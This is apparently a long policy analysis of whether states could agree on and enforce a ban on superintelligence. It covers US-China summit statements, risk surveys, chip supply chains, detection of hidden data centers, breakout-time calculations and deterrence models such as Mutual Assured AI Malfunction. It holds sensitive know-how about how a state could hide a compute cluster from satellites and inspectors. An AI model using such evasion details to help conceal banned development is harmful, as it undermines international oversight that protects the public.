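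These names do not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence. American documents now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, because Trump has decided that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House says Xi agreed to the term. Using it so broadly makes it harder to tell what officials believe. When Trump promises to encourage super intelligence, he may be talking about chatbots and data centers, and he may never have considered the kind of system that the MIRI draft would prohibit.

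BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed on "minimum guardrails," and that Trump said in November he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, though without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in more detail. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. These commitments would not stop either government from building superintelligence as fast as it could.

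### Russia, North Korea and Iran

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the three leaders' first joint meeting. Their declaration covered nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons, reform of the United Nations, energy supplies and the International Criminal Court. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), a report from Russian state media, mentions no commitment on AI in the declaration. The declaration shows only what all three leaders chose to include, so Putin might have been willing to make such a commitment.

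The September summit gave no evidence of whether Kim Jong Un or Iran's leaders fear superintelligence. Trump and Xi discussed both countries and agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, but that only shows how the United States and China see Iran. The two governments' record on nuclear weapons doesn't reveal their view of AI either, because nuclear weapons mainly threaten an enemy, while superintelligence could also threaten the country that builds it.

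### What experts and the public think

Experts who spoke out in 2026 disagreed widely about the size of the risk. A UN scientific report warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was not unreasonable, but that nobody knew how to estimate the chance reliably. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the Sanders bill, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

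A leader might also notice that these people find it hard to explain how AI would kill everyone. Coxon admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey and said he needed to work on it. He also said that going more slowly could reduce the risk to zero, which supports delay more than a permanent ban.

Surveys cover more researchers but are older. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents, and up to 51.4 percent, depending on how the question was asked, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043.

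Roussel and colleagues cite several polls of the American public, and The New Republic cites a more recent one by the news outlet Heatmap.

| Poll | View | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction | 43% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% |
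| Heatmap, August 2026 | Opposed to data centers in their communities | 75% |

The 64 percent figure is the most relevant, but it comes from a group that campaigns for a prohibition. Its wording also makes development conditional on safety, and few people would favor building something before it was safe. Respondents might answer differently if the question mentioned China or the loss of economic benefits. Roussel and colleagues say that Reuters/Ipsos corroborated the result, but that poll came two years earlier and asked a different question. The Heatmap result could reflect worries about electricity bills or noise as easily as fear of extinction.

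These polls don't measure public opinion in China. They are also weak evidence of how a leader would act, since Trump has kept promoting data centers despite widespread opposition.

### Is fear approaching the level a ban needs?

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as costly, and that a moratorium may be closer to serving their self-interest than most people assume. They cite a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI systems, as well as several government actions. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety test results. The next month, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

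Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States, Britain and their partners. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, which is probably the best evidence here because it shows that both leading powers were once willing to sign the same warning. But most of the evidence predates 2025, and Trump removed one of the clearest signs of official concern when he revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In 2026, researchers, company leaders and some legislators became much more alarmed, but there was no similar change in the White House.

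A more basic problem is that the evidence measures concern, whereas the model of Roussel and colleagues depends on how leaders weigh a catastrophe against victory. In the model, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race each honor a joint pause only if C, the harm they assign to a catastrophe, is above about 1.6. A worried official's C could be 1 or 10. Having a safety institute doesn't show that a government would honor a pause either, since a government that planned to win the race would also want to test its models.

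In the model, a state with a comfortable lead has good reason to accept a joint pause. Trump believes that the United States has such a lead, of at least a year and perhaps two. Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters on September 26 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," and complained that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, but a leader who thinks the risk is close to zero sees no benefit in pausing.

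Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such differences in belief. They also note that a ruling party's efforts to stay in power can lead it to act against the country's long-term interest. Their claim that concern is rising is well supported for experts and for part of the public, but the evidence does not show that Trump or Xi is close to the threshold.

### Belief, statements and common knowledge

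What leaders say in public may differ from what they believe. Trump has several reasons to understate any fear he has. He thinks talk of danger helps China, he has promised voters an economic boom, and his 2026 financial disclosures list millions of dollars in technology stock purchases. A leader who admitted that superintelligence might kill everyone would also have to explain why his country was still developing more powerful AI.

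Other leaders have reasons to overstate their fear, though they may be sincere. A government that is behind might hope to persuade the country that is ahead to slow down, and a government with no prospect of building superintelligence gives up little by calling for restraint. Legislators in opposition can propose a ban that they won't have to negotiate or enforce.

A rival learns little from a leader's warnings about superintelligence, because a leader who doesn't fear it can easily give the same warnings. Suppose American officials start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Xi fears superintelligence enough to accept a ban. If a frightened Xi would call for human control of AI 95 percent of the time, and an unfrightened one would do so 80 percent of the time to slow the Americans down, his speeches should raise the officials' estimate only to 54 percent. An offer to open China's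 data centers to foreign inspectors would be much stronger evidence. If a frightened Xi had a 50 percent chance of making that offer and an unfrightened one only 5 percent, it would raise the estimate from 50 to 91 percent.

Chinese officials face the same problem in reverse. They cannot safely assume that Trump is privately more worried than he sounds. If Xi thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the United States will build superintelligence whatever China does, he can put the chance of American compliance at 30 percent at most. With the values used earlier (D = 9W and L = W), he would then comply only if he put the risk of catastrophe above 27 percent. Trump's dismissals could therefore lead even a fairly frightened Chinese leader to build superintelligence.

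Even if both men were privately frightened, their fear would not yet be common knowledge. The new dialogue could help, especially if officials use it to share evidence about accidents such as the July break-in. But the two governments have to agree on what they are discussing, and the American habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" makes that harder.

In the Shenzhen declaration, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's joint 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Each of the three knows that the other two have publicly acknowledged this. They have made no comparable statement that a race to superintelligence cannot be won.

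## Whether a defecting state could build superintelligence, and be seen doing it

A leader who wanted to defy a ban would need chips, electricity, skilled people and good algorithms. Nobody knows how much of each it would take to build superintelligence, but today's most advanced systems give some idea. Scher and colleagues write that work at the frontier requires thousands of specialized chips, and that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance it. Chips are the easiest of these to control because so few companies can make them.

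### Who makes the chips

American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them. To print the circuits, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce. MIRI's technical governance team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies joined a ban, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. Outsiders' existing chips would also wear out and become obsolete.

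A defecting state could not realistically make its own frontier AI chips in a secret factory for now. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that a plant able to make them is too large and complex to build covertly, and that this will probably stay true for several years.

Smuggling is a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total computing power. A ban could require much closer tracking of chips than export controls do, but millions of chips would already have been sold when it began.

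### Where the chips are

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. China's domestic industry will not close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

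Russia is much further behind. *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a Wall Street Journal report from late 2025 reprinted in To Vima, found that Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84 percent below their prewar level. Russian chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometer chips by 2030, whereas TSMC already makes AI chips with much finer 4- to 6-nanometer processes. At least 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022 and have not returned. The best Russian model ranked 25th when users compared models in Russian. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights and courts as well as war and sanctions.

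Kiselev sees the same weakness in Iran, where sanctions helped local technology companies grow in the 2010s until members of the elite seized them and many entrepreneurs gave up. That history suggests Iran would struggle to build a frontier AI industry, but it isn't evidence of how many chips the government has.

North Korea mostly adapts other people's technology. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes North Korean workers who use false identities to get remote jobs abroad, some of them at AI companies, where they earn money and sometimes steal intellectual property. The country's military intelligence agency also appears to be setting up an AI research center near the leading universities. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports that the country has been smuggling in hardware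 for hacking and AI development. These efforts fall far short of a frontier AI program, but they show that the government wants the technology and has experience stealing it.

Both Russia and North Korea get hardware through China. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 percent of Russia's imported AI chips in 2024, up from 22 percent in 2021. A ban could therefore keep both countries short of chips if China enforced it, but probably not otherwise.

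### How long a pause would last

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, others would need about six months to reach the point where it stopped. If the United States and China both paused but no other country was bound, catching up would take perhaps a couple of years. These estimates don't include the time needed to get from that point to superintelligence, which could be much longer.

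A rough calculation can test them against the 2026 figures. Suppose the leaders make no progress while a country outside the pause keeps improving its algorithms threefold each year, the rate the MIRI draft assumes. A country with one-ninth of the leaders' computing power would then catch up in two years. China has received about one-seventh as much computing power as the United States since 2022, so it would need about 1.8 years.

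By this measure, six months is too short, but China might need less time than the calculation suggests. It could concentrate its chips on one project, whereas American companies compete with each other and use many of their chips to serve customers. It could also learn from American models. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) judges that the United States is still ahead in frontier models and advanced computing, but that could mean a lead of a few months or of two years.

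The estimate for other countries is harder to check. Together they have more chips than China, but no single country has a comparable share, and American companies own many of the data centers abroad. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A country with one-fiftieth of America's computing power would need about 3.6 years to catch up, or less if it seized foreign-owned data centers on its territory. The first state to threaten a US-China pause might therefore be a rich country with many data centers rather than one of the states people usually call rogue.

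### Finding a hidden data center

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, preventing misuse of the chips in monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They think the first two are feasible with current technology. New chips come from a handful of factories, and if inspectors can't tell what a monitored facility is doing, they can have its power cut off. Finding hidden chips is the hardest task, and it gets harder as the facilities holding them get smaller.

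Under the MIRI draft, governments would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Locating every cluster above the legal limit of 16 H100-equivalents would take two years.

Sales records would give inspectors a good start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch searched for large data centers using permits, company documents and satellite images, and located only 15 percent of the total, though it did not look for smaller sites.

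Large data centers are visible from space because they need heavy electrical equipment and unusually large cooling systems. In one test of satellite images, a computer program recognized every data center that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

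The next table shows what a hidden cluster could do at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume. The MIRI draft would allow runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. Earlier proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which represents a much more ambitious project in the table.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Visibility if nobody tries to hide it |
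|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy to see |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 317 years | Looks like an ordinary building |

A state could therefore break the draft's limit in a building that satellites would probably miss. To complete the larger run within a few years, it would need a site that satellites can usually see. If a single rogue state obtained one-hundredth as many chips as smugglers have brought into China, it would have about 6,600. With those chips, it could exceed the draft's limit in under two days, but the larger run would take almost five years.

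A government that deliberately concealed its project would have better odds. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other states could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Electricity records are of limited help because many factories and cryptocurrency mines also use 10 megawatts around the clock. Inspectors can use the records to choose which sites to visit, and anyone who gets inside a large data center will recognize it at once.

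### The odds of catching a cheat

Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the overall chance of catching a determined state, which would depend on secret intelligence capabilities. A narrower calculation is possible for tampering with chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip that could report how the chip was being used or refuse forbidden work. Inspectors would test a random sample of the finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand, and a state had tampered with n chips, the chance of catching at least one would be

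1 − 0.999^n.

Sampling is much better at exposing a large scheme than a small one, with a 63 percent chance of detection for 1,000 chips but only about 10 percent for 100.

The same is true of whistleblowers. Suppose 500 people know about a secret project and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 92 percent. With 50 people, it is 22 percent. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be useful for clusters of every size, partly because states would adopt a ban only if many people were already worried about AI. However, the Soviet Union hid the full scale of its biological weapons program for 17 years. People who fear their government, or believe that the enemy is cheating too, may be much less likely to talk than those in this example.

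Inspectors would combine several methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, the methods in a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative include satellites, power monitoring, on-site inspectors, cameras, devices that measure what chips are doing, and protection for whistleblowers. If three independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a site in a year, their combined chance would be 66 percent in one year and 88 percent over two. Real methods are not fully independent, since a state that hides a building well probably chooses its staff carefully too. Mauricio Baker and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that researchers still don't know enough about how to combine such methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses.

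Koopmanschap and Barten also found that most proposals focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones. This may be the wrong emphasis for a ban between rivals, because a state that intended to cheat would not do so where foreign inspectors were present.

### Why the barrier wears away

These odds get worse as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, then in just over four years a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any monitoring. The 10^27 run would by then take 10^25 FLOP, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could finish it in four months instead of 32 years.

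Lowering the legal limits would not solve this problem for long. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these machines, and think it would be wrong to try.

The next table shows how much the draft's restrictions on research could matter if they succeeded. It gives the time a state with only a fraction of the computing power of today's leaders would need to match them if they made no further progress.

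| Share of the leaders' computing power | Needs fall 3-fold a year | Needs fall 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-seventh | 1.8 years | 4.8 years |
| One-hundredth | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| One-thousandth | 6.3 years | 17 years |

The slower rate is only an illustration. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how much a ban on research would slow progress to future work, but the answer may determine whether a ban can last for decades. Even at the slower rate, a state with one-thousandth of the leaders' computing power would catch up within the ban's lifetime as envisaged in the MIRI draft. Chip wear would not prevent the state from advancing either. If it lost a fifth of its chips each year while its algorithms improved threefold, its effective computing power would still grow by a factor of 2.4 a year.

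Algorithms sometimes improve suddenly, without the warning that steady progress would give. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A comparable discovery in a secret laboratory could make a ban's limits obsolete before anyone else knew about it.

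The threefold rate, however, comes from a period when companies with huge numbers of chips tested many ideas and published some of them. A poor, isolated country might progress much more slowly, especially if a ban stopped others from publishing anything it could copy. MIRI's team expects that a rogue state with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage.

### Stolen models and automated researchers

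A defector can start from models with public weights, and some leading Russian models already build on Chinese ones. Small models have also become surprisingly good. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks despite being almost 90 times smaller. A state with few chips can run such a model and try to improve it.

Stealing an unreleased model could save even more time, since the thief would get the result of a huge training run without needing the chips for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests that the United States might not need an international agreement if it could maintain its lead through strong export controls and very strong security for its models' weights. Both conditions look doubtful, given how many chips smugglers have brought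 into China and how actively North Korea seeks jobs at AI companies.

Breakout time could therefore be much shorter than an estimate based on chip count. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence required a run of 10^27 FLOP and that a state had 10,000 hidden H100s.

| Starting point | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the chips | 3.2 years |
| Waits one year for algorithms that need a third of the computation | 2.1 years, including the wait |
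| An existing model that removes the need for nine-tenths of the computation | 4 months |

The last figure assumes that the existing model is already much of the way to superintelligence, which may not be true of any model today. The assumption will be more accurate if a ban comes after companies have trained much more powerful models.

AI systems that do AI research, one of Dario Amodei's reasons for calling for a slowdown, could shorten the time further. A state like Russia that has lost many of its best engineers could replace some of them with copies of a capable model. Those copies need chips to run on, so a state with few chips would have few of these researchers. However, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same chips can support more of these researchers each year.

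Automated research would also make a secret project harder to detect. In the example above, reducing the project's staff from 500 people to 50 cut the chance of a whistleblower from 92 to 22 percent. Inspectors might also learn little from interviews if most of the researchers were programs.

Scher and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They argue that governments have to halt AI development before anyone trains a system that can automate much of it. After that, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as limit training, which would be much more intrusive. Their draft mainly limits training, so if the models of 2026 can already do much of this research, it needs stricter rules on their use.

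Epoch finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, so each year of delay leaves governments with many more chips to find. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government data centers probably did not yet exist, but that this might change as governments recognized the stakes.

Rogue states may be years away from superintelligence, and time for a ban may still be running out. Russia, Iran and North Korea could not match the frontier soon with their own chips and scientists. But they would need fewer of both as algorithms improved, and a published or stolen model could save them years. MIRI's team thinks that a coalition could now contain a country with few chips, but that this will get harder the longer governments wait.

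### How quickly others could respond

A ban that cannot prevent every violation may still be stable if other states can respond in time. Aarne and Petrie show this with a model of two rivals under an agreement. If one catches the other cheating, it abandons the agreement too and they race.

Let compliance by both states be worth 1, and let both defeat and catastrophe be worth 0. Let v be the value of winning, q the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and h the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating then has an expected value of v(1 − q)h, and the agreement is stable if

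v(1 − q)h < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest v might be 1.5 and q 10 percent. At those values, neither state would gain by cheating as long as h is below 74 percent. If a rival notices at once, the cheater has hardly any head start and h is close to 50 percent, so cheating is worth only about 0.68. If the cheater can work in secret until h reaches 90 percent, cheating is worth 1.22 and the agreement fails.

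In the break-even formula, this leader has a W of 0.5 and a D of 1, so q* is about 33 percent. A leader who put the risk at only 10 percent would therefore build if the rival could never respond. A fast response is especially valuable against leaders who discount the danger, because it can deter them when fear of the technology would not.

The faster a secret lead grows, the less time other states have to act. If each month of hidden work adds 2 percentage points to the defecting state's chance of winning, starting from 50 percent, the others have a year before that chance reaches 74 percent. If AI-run research raises the gain to 5 points a month, they have less than five months. Faster research could therefore make a ban unstable even if its inspections were once adequate and have not changed.

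The result is sensitive to how much a leader wants to win. If v is 2 instead of 1.5, h has to stay below 56 percent, which would require almost immediate detection. The limit on h would then return to roughly 75 percent only if the risk of catastrophe were about 33 percent. Aarne and Petrie also concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, so cheating may be more tempting than their model implies.

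Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips reported violations than if chips blocked them. In the model, if chips only report what they are doing, a state that detects its rival cheating can immediately use its own chips to catch up. If every chip blocks forbidden work, a state that secretly found a way around the restriction could pull far ahead while its rival's chips remained locked. The drawback of relying on reporting is that if the agreement collapsed, both states would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips they could use in a dangerous race.

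Decommissioning the world's AI chips to lengthen breakout time involves a similar tradeoff. A state that discovered a hidden project would have no chips of its own to help it catch up, so it would have to stop the project some other way.

The coalition would probably not want to race a country with few chips, even though it could easily win, because racing would create the danger that the ban exists to prevent. Its members would have to find the project, agree on what the evidence meant and stop the work, all within the breakout time. A breakout time of 3.2 years would let them spend one year searching and another arguing, and still leave more than a year to act. With four months, they would have to do all of this in less time than governments usually take to settle even a minor dispute over inspections.

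## How a coalition can change a doubting leader's calculation

A coalition would much rather deter a secret project than have to find and stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on deterrence for leaders who dismiss the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they imagine that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believe their own survival depends on nobody building superintelligence. If these powers made it clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives, a leader who doubted the danger but believed that they feared it probably wouldn't want to test them.

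### How often the coalition has to succeed

A leader who sees a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, with a W of 1 and a D of 9, values building at 0.5 and would break a ban that nobody enforced. Now suppose the coalition has a chance, s, of stopping the project before it succeeds, and that this would cost the leader 2 in wrecked equipment, lost trade and perhaps a lost war. Building is then worth

0.5(1 − s) − 2s,

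which is negative if s is above 20 percent. More generally, let V be the value of building if nobody interferes, F the leader's loss if the coalition stops the project, and b the value of complying. The leader complies if

s > (V − b) / (V + F).

| Leader | V | b | F | Chance of being stopped that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a 5% risk | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 20% |
| The same, but gains from membership | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 10% |
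| The same, but failure costs four times as much | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 6% |
| Sees no risk at all | 1 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| Sees a 5% risk and prizes victory three times as much | 2.4 | 0 | 2 | 55% |
| Sees a 5% risk and is sure to lose power by complying | 0.5 | −9 | 11 | 83% |

A coalition can therefore deter someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, perhaps more easily than someone who badly wants to win. The last leader is the hardest to deter. If falling from power were already the worst thing that could happen, the coalition could threaten nothing worse, F would be 9, and only certain failure would deter that leader.

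If the coalition has a 70 percent chance of finding a project in time, a 60 percent chance of agreeing to act and a 70 percent chance of acting effectively, s is about 29 percent. That is enough to deter the first leader in the table but not the one who sees no risk. If the chance that the coalition agrees to act falls to 40 percent, s drops just below 20 percent and neither leader is deterred. A leader also acts on their own estimate of s, which may be much lower than the coalition's.

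The coalition also has to impose its penalties before the project succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence a country can retaliate after an attack. A state that had built a superintelligence and kept control of it might have little to fear from anyone's retaliation.

### Benefits, chips and trade

MIRI's technical governance team would start by offering benefits to states that join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. The cost of monitoring could otherwise deter small countries from joining, especially at first, when a few members would have to watch many outsiders. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to attract nearly every other state through their influence and their lead in AI, and sanctions would be available for states that are reluctant to join.

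Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review inducements that other researchers have proposed. Members might pool money and talent in a joint laboratory, or leading states might share AI technology with those far behind, which could also benefit the leading states if it won them customers. The laboratory is harder to reconcile with a ban, because several proposals would let it train models above the limit that applied to everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues give the laboratory no exemption in their own "Conditional AI Safety Treaty." Under that treaty, developers could exceed a compute threshold if they submitted to audits, and states would halt a model's development if government AI safety institutes judged its risk unacceptable. A doubting leader might accept this more readily than a ban, because work could continue until someone found a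 problem. But a state that later defected would start with more advanced AI than it would have had under a ban.

A promised benefit raises b only if the leader expects to keep receiving it. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* lists the continued enforcement of benefit-sharing as one of the difficulties facing agreements on advanced AI. If the coalition provides remote access to its chips, it can cut off a member that cheats, but the member may worry about losing access for some unrelated reason. Chips delivered to the member's own territory are a more reliable benefit, but they shorten its breakout time.

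Withholding chips from outsiders lowers V, because a project without enough chips is less likely to succeed, and raises s, because the coalition has longer to find the project. MIRI's team also proposes denying outsiders skilled people. Members would make it illegal for their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved to a rogue state would risk arrest. The coalition would also fund safer jobs for former AI developers, so a rogue state would have to pay more to hire them.

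Private companies may also have reasons to oppose the ban. If firms outside it spend less on safety and monitoring, they can undercut firms inside it, which then have a reason to lobby their governments against joining. The outside firms will lobby too, because they stand to make huge profits by building AI close to superintelligence and would never be held liable for a catastrophe that killed everyone. MIRI's team expects reluctance to join to spread, since even responsible firms won't want to compete with such rivals. It proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-party states.

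An import ban would protect firms in their home markets, which would include most of the world's richest customers if both the United States and China joined. It would not protect their sales in countries outside the coalition, and customs officers can do little about a model that anyone can download for free. Scholefield and colleagues describe a broader version, proposed in 2023 by Robert Trager of Oxford and others. An international body would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones to keep their certificates. Each new member would mean more lost trade for states that stayed out. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

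Some of these measures don't depend on Washington or Beijing. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to open their combined markets only to companies that accept safety tests and independent audits. Trager now sees little near-term hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of his *Foreign Affairs* article, proposes a new international body to set standards for AI, modeled on those in global finance. Market access is a powerful incentive for a company that wants customers, but a much weaker one for a government that wants military dominance, because a secret weapons project has nothing to sell.

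### Sanctions, and a promise to punish

MIRI's team cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is an odd choice, since it built its bomb despite sanctions. Sanctions take time to do harm, and a government that expects to win a decisive advantage may be willing to endure them until it does.

The shorter the project, the more severe sanctions have to be to deter it. Suppose the first leader in the table, for whom building is worth 0.5, faces sanctions from the first day of a project until it succeeds. If the project takes 3.2 years, sanctions have to do more than about 0.16 of harm a year to deter the leader. If the coalition needs a year to discover the project, that rises to about 0.23. If the leader starts with a stolen model and needs only four months, the figure is 1.5 a year even if sanctions begin at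 once. A year of such sanctions would be 1.5 times as bad for the leader as superintelligence would be good. Few trade measures could do that much harm to a government that had prepared for them.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a different kind of punishment, based on a public agreement that anyone who breaks a ban should lose more than they gained by it. He mainly expects the future superintelligence to do the punishing. If it shared human values, it would recognize treachery and might refuse to reward the people who broke a promise by building it. Developers would find it hard to keep a famous agreement out of its training data. Manheim also thinks the plan needs no new institutions.

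The first leader in the table would give up if the expected punishment took away more than about 53 percent of the prize. If the penalty were twice the leader's gain, a 27 percent chance that the superintelligence would impose it would be enough. But the idea works best on leaders who expect to build something with a conscience. A doubting leader more likely expects a machine that simply obeys. Manheim answers that a system with no regard for promises would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its makers, but this leader already rejects that claim. He presents the agreement as a marginal improvement, which seems right.

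If human governments adopted the same principle, a penalty slightly larger than the gain would rarely be enough, because the coalition wouldn't catch everyone. With V at 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5, it would have to stop more than half of all attempts. If it could stop only one in ten, the penalty would have to be nine times the gain.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival powers would stop each other from building superintelligence even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state lost control of a superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate them. Either way, the rivals would have reason to sabotage the project first, and a government that expects sabotage has little reason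 to try.

This reasoning does not require anyone to believe that superintelligence would cause human extinction. A Chinese leader who thought American engineers would keep perfect control of their system might be even more eager to stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly aggressive measures. A state would begin by spying on a rival's developers, which might take only a flaw in their phones or office chat software. Next it could secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, attack the same targets physically, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the rival could protect itself by building underground. A buried data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the whole project could cost several hundred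 billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's willingness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They think data centers should be far from cities and governments should use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They consider a voluntary moratorium implausible because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. They also predict that states will break any treaty that lacks the threat of force.

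Critics have focused on whether rivals would know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments may miss a decisive advance or think they see one that hasn't happened. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear weapons.

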